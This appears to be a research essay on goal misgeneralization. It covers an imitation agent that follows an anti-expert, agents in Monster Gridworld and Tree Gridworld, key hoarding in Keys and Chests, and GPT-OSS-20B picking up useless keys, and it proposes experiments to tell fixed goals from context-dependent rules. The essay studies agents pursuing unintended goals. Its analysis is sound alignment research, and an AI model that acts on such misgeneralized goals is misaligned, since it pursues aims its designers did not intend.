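In training, the expert was right whenever it was in view, so if the agent entered a wrong sphere, its best response was to watch the expert more closely. A rule of staying with the partner after a penalty would have worked well in training but would work very badly with an anti-expert. Nobody has shown that the agent learned this rule, but nothing in training would have discouraged it.

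Besides learning from reward, the network was trained to predict its partner's position relative to itself at each step. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* calls the error in this prediction the attention loss. The loss didn't reward the agent for being near its partner, and it was switched off while the agent was alone. But it pushed the network to keep track of the partner, and agents trained without it failed to solve even part of the task. So the rewards, though correct, weren't the only thing that shaped what the agent attended to.

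The team measured how much an agent gained from its partner by comparing its score with the expert present throughout (A_full), present for the first half only (A_half) and absent (A_solo). If E is the expert's own score, the measure is

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E.

An agent that ignores its partner scores about 0. A perfect follower with no memory scores ½ + ¼ = 0.75, and one that also remembers the tour scores 1.

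In a small, flat world with four spheres, CT rose to 0.75 as an agent learned to follow an expert, then approached 1 as the agent learned to remember. With further training, CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to find the order by trying spheres and using the results, and it then visited them more efficiently than the expert. This kind of network can therefore learn to choose its targets from its rewards.

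The agent that met the anti-expert was trained differently. An automatic curriculum kept CT between about 0.75 and 0.85 by adjusting the world's size, the terrain, the obstacles, and the expert's speed and chance of disappearing. In a simpler experiment that varied only the world's size, a steady supply of new tasks stopped the agent from reaching the independent stage. The final agent also trained with five spheres, where guessing is much less likely to succeed than with four.

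On the binding reading, these are two different rules for choosing a target from context, one using the partner and the other using the rewards. The difficulty of the training tasks influenced which rule the agent learned. The fixed-objective reading can instead describe one agent as having the goal of imitating and the other as having the goal of earning points. Pairing the independent agent with an anti-expert would show whether it has stopped relying on partners or can merely act without one when none is present.

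### When the partner leaves or changes its route

*Goal Misgeneralization* lists the agent's wrong goal as "imitate demonstration". The agent could also be described as taking the order from its partner and then pursuing that order. Under either description, the agent would follow an anti-expert for as long as it is present, so the main test cannot distinguish them.

An anti-expert that leaves midway makes a better test, because an agent that only wants to go where its partner goes should lose its aim when the partner disappears, while one that has learned a visiting order from the partner should continue with the wrong order. The original team had already run this test. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* plots an episode in which the partner demonstrates a wrong tour for half the time and then vanishes, and the agent keeps repeating the wrong tour by itself.

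In another episode, the partner visited the spheres in the right order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong order. The agent followed the partner into the wrong spheres, even though it had already seen the right order and earned points from it.

Together, the tests distinguish three simple rules:

| Partner's behaviour | Go only where the partner goes | Learn the order once and keep to it | Follow a visible partner, otherwise repeat its tour | What the agent did |
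|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong throughout | Wrong tour | Wrong tour | Wrong tour | Wrong tour |
| Right, then leaves | Loses its aim | Right tour | Right tour | Right tour |
| Wrong, then leaves | Loses its aim | Wrong tour | Wrong tour | Wrong tour |
| Right, then wrong | Switches to the wrong tour | Right tour | Switches to the wrong tour | Switched to the wrong tour |

Only the rule in the fourth column fits every row. The agent follows a visible partner over its own memory, and it follows either one despite penalties. The last two rows rest on one plotted episode each, so they show that the agent can behave this way but not how often it does. The second row has more support because the agent kept scoring well for several further stretches of 900 steps after the expert left, even though its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps in total.

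The rule that fits is a binding, because where the agent gets its next target depends on whether the expert is in view. The team found neurons in the agent's memory that encode the expert's presence or absence. Another neuron was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether the sphere had brought a point or a penalty. That neuron alone could not help the agent notice its mistakes, though others might have recorded the rewards.

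A fixed objective can also explain all four rows if imitation includes copying remembered demonstrations. The single aim would be "reproduce the most recent demonstration". This also explains the agent's direction. Over 1,000 trials, every complete tour the agent made was in the direction its partner had shown, although the reverse direction would have earned just as much. That result is also consistent with the binding reading, since a rule that copies the partner's order would naturally copy its direction.

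Whether the agent remembers a route through the landscape or an order of colours remains in dispute. The team acknowledges that its experiments do not separate the two, and suggests moving the spheres when the expert leaves while keeping the rewarded order the same. An agent that remembered the route would go to where the spheres used to be, and "imitate" would be the better description of what it does. An agent that remembered the order would find each sphere in its new place, and it would then make sense to say that the demonstration had set its targets.

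### Partners that are sometimes wrong

The original team proposed training with a wider range of partners, including some that are noisy and some that have their own objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore for itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* endorses the idea, but its experiment on more varied training was in CoinRun.

Noisy partners may help less than partners with other objectives. Although the trained agent had never met a noisy expert in training, it could already learn and remember the order from an expert with up to 30% noise in its movements. Following a noisy partner remains a good policy as long as the partner is still heading for the right spheres, so the agent gains little from checking its rewards.

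Even plainly wrong partners would have to appear fairly often in training. In the ten-sphere example, an agent that always follows its partner scores 12 points less in an episode with an anti-expert than an agent that stops following after three penalties. If one training episode in 100 had an anti-expert, the average loss would be 0.12 points per episode, compared with the 10 points the agent earns from following an expert. The minimax-regret study of the cheese maze suggests that ordinary training can leave a gap of that kind uncorrected.

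### Shields after the monsters have gone

In Monster Gridworld, a game from *Goal Misgeneralization*, the right target changes partway through an episode. Each episode starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 board. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the encounter destroys the monster and uses up the shield. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain.

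The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. There are almost always monsters on the board during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short episodes rarely saw a board without them. In the longer test, these agents often played well enough to destroy every monster, which put them in an unfamiliar situation. They then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples.

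The agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Their training had included boards without monsters, which was enough to correct the rule.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a range of aims that fit the short episodes, from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are present, and places the short-episode agents somewhere in the middle. This fits the fixed-objective reading if the agents assign constant values to apples and shields, but it also fits the binding reading if their preference for shields depends on monsters without disappearing completely when the monsters are gone. For example, a network that has mostly seen boards with several monsters might learn to value shields less as the number of monsters falls, and extrapolate to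 a weak preference for shields when there are none.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could place an apple and a shield equally far from the agent and reduce the number of distant monsters from five to zero. If the agent assigns constant values, its choice should stay the same, whereas if it follows a conditional rule, it should choose the shield less often as the monsters disappear. It would also help to examine each network separately, because the published curves average eight networks. An intermediate curve could come from mixing networks that always prefer shields with networks that learned the intended rule.

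A decline would rule out a constant preference for shields, the fixed objective that the failure seems to suggest. It would not show how many final goals the agent has, because shields, like keys, may be only a means.

### Measuring a rule against its context

In another game, Tree Gridworld, the same researchers did measure an agent's choices against the circumstances that should govern them. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, on a board that holds up to ten. With n trees left, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

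0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11,

with a minimum of one in a million. That is about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one, but chopping the last tree reduces it to the minimum. A good agent should chop freely when there are many trees and hold back when there are few.

This agent learned continuously in a world that never reset. At various points, the researchers measured its "affinity" for trees with one to ten trees on the board, where 0 means acting at random and 1 means going greedily for trees. When the agent's reward first peaked, it still had a noticeable affinity for trees when only one to three were left, and it removed every tree from most of its worlds. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave the last few alone. Its final policy had an affinity near zero when there were six or fewer trees and a much higher one when there were seven or more.

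A single aim of chopping as many trees as possible over the long run would produce that jump, because it makes restraint worthwhile when trees are scarce, whereas a constant value for chopping a tree right away would not produce it. The early failure is harder to interpret because the agent was still learning and had never experienced the consequences of deforestation. *Goal Misgeneralization* treats it as an agent with the wrong goal, but the agent may instead not have learned yet how trees grow back. Either way, the measurements are useful because they show how the agent's choices vary with context, and the other games in this group have no such measurements.

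### Hoarding keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on Keys and Chests, where it had to learn how much a key is worth. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had the reverse. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, every key opens a chest that would otherwise stay shut, but in a test maze with six keys and three chests, the last three keys the agent collects are useless.

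The intended rule is to fetch another key only if the remaining chests outnumber the keys the agent holds. In training, that condition always held while there were keys left to fetch, so "fetch any key you can see" worked just as well. Training also did little to discourage collecting keys before opening chests, because with the group's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 30-step delay reduces a chest's reward by only about 3%.

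In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to value keys because collecting them brings success more often than opening chests does. This could be a fixed preference for keys or a rule suited to scarcity, but the two differ only if the rule takes scarcity into account. "Fetch any key" does not, so it is the same as a fixed preference, even though it works well when keys are scarce. A rule that compared the number of keys with the number of chests should have changed the agent's behaviour when keys became plentiful. A fixed preference therefore fits the agent's behaviour better, at least as a first description.

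The agent sometimes visited chests before it had all the keys, and the published account does not identify why. If the agent gives keys and chests constant values, it should do this when a chest is much closer than the next key. If it has learned a binding, the number of keys it holds or the number of chests left should have some influence. Researchers could test this by keeping distances fixed and changing only those numbers. They could also vary the ratio of keys to chests in small steps to see whether the hoarding fades anywhere between the training ratio and its reverse.

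Perception also seems to be involved. The game displays the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the picture, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those, leaving a chest unopened. It apparently mistook them for keys in the maze. An agent with a strong fixed preference for keys would get stuck in this way, but so would one with the rule "go to a key if you can see one, otherwise go to a chest", because it would always seem to see another key. The mistake is therefore evidence about what the network recognises as a key, but provides little evidence about how it chooses between keys and chests.

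### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on grid navigation and found a milder tendency to pick up useless keys. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, the model fetched the key in all of its 100 runs. In a version with the key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves in that version were suboptimal, but three quarters of those went towards the key. In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

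Unlike the agent in Keys and Chests, the model mostly adjusted to whether a key was useful. A constant preference for keys would have to be weak to fit the 17% figure. The 100% figure with the door can be explained without any such preference, since the key was the only way to the goal. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

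The model's attraction to the key could also come from the prompt, which explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. The researchers give this one prompt for all three versions of the grid. A model that applied the instruction too broadly would fetch a key even when it opened nothing. Rerunning the grids that have no door, with the key still marked on the map but no mention of doors in the prompt, would show how much of the attraction came from the instructions.
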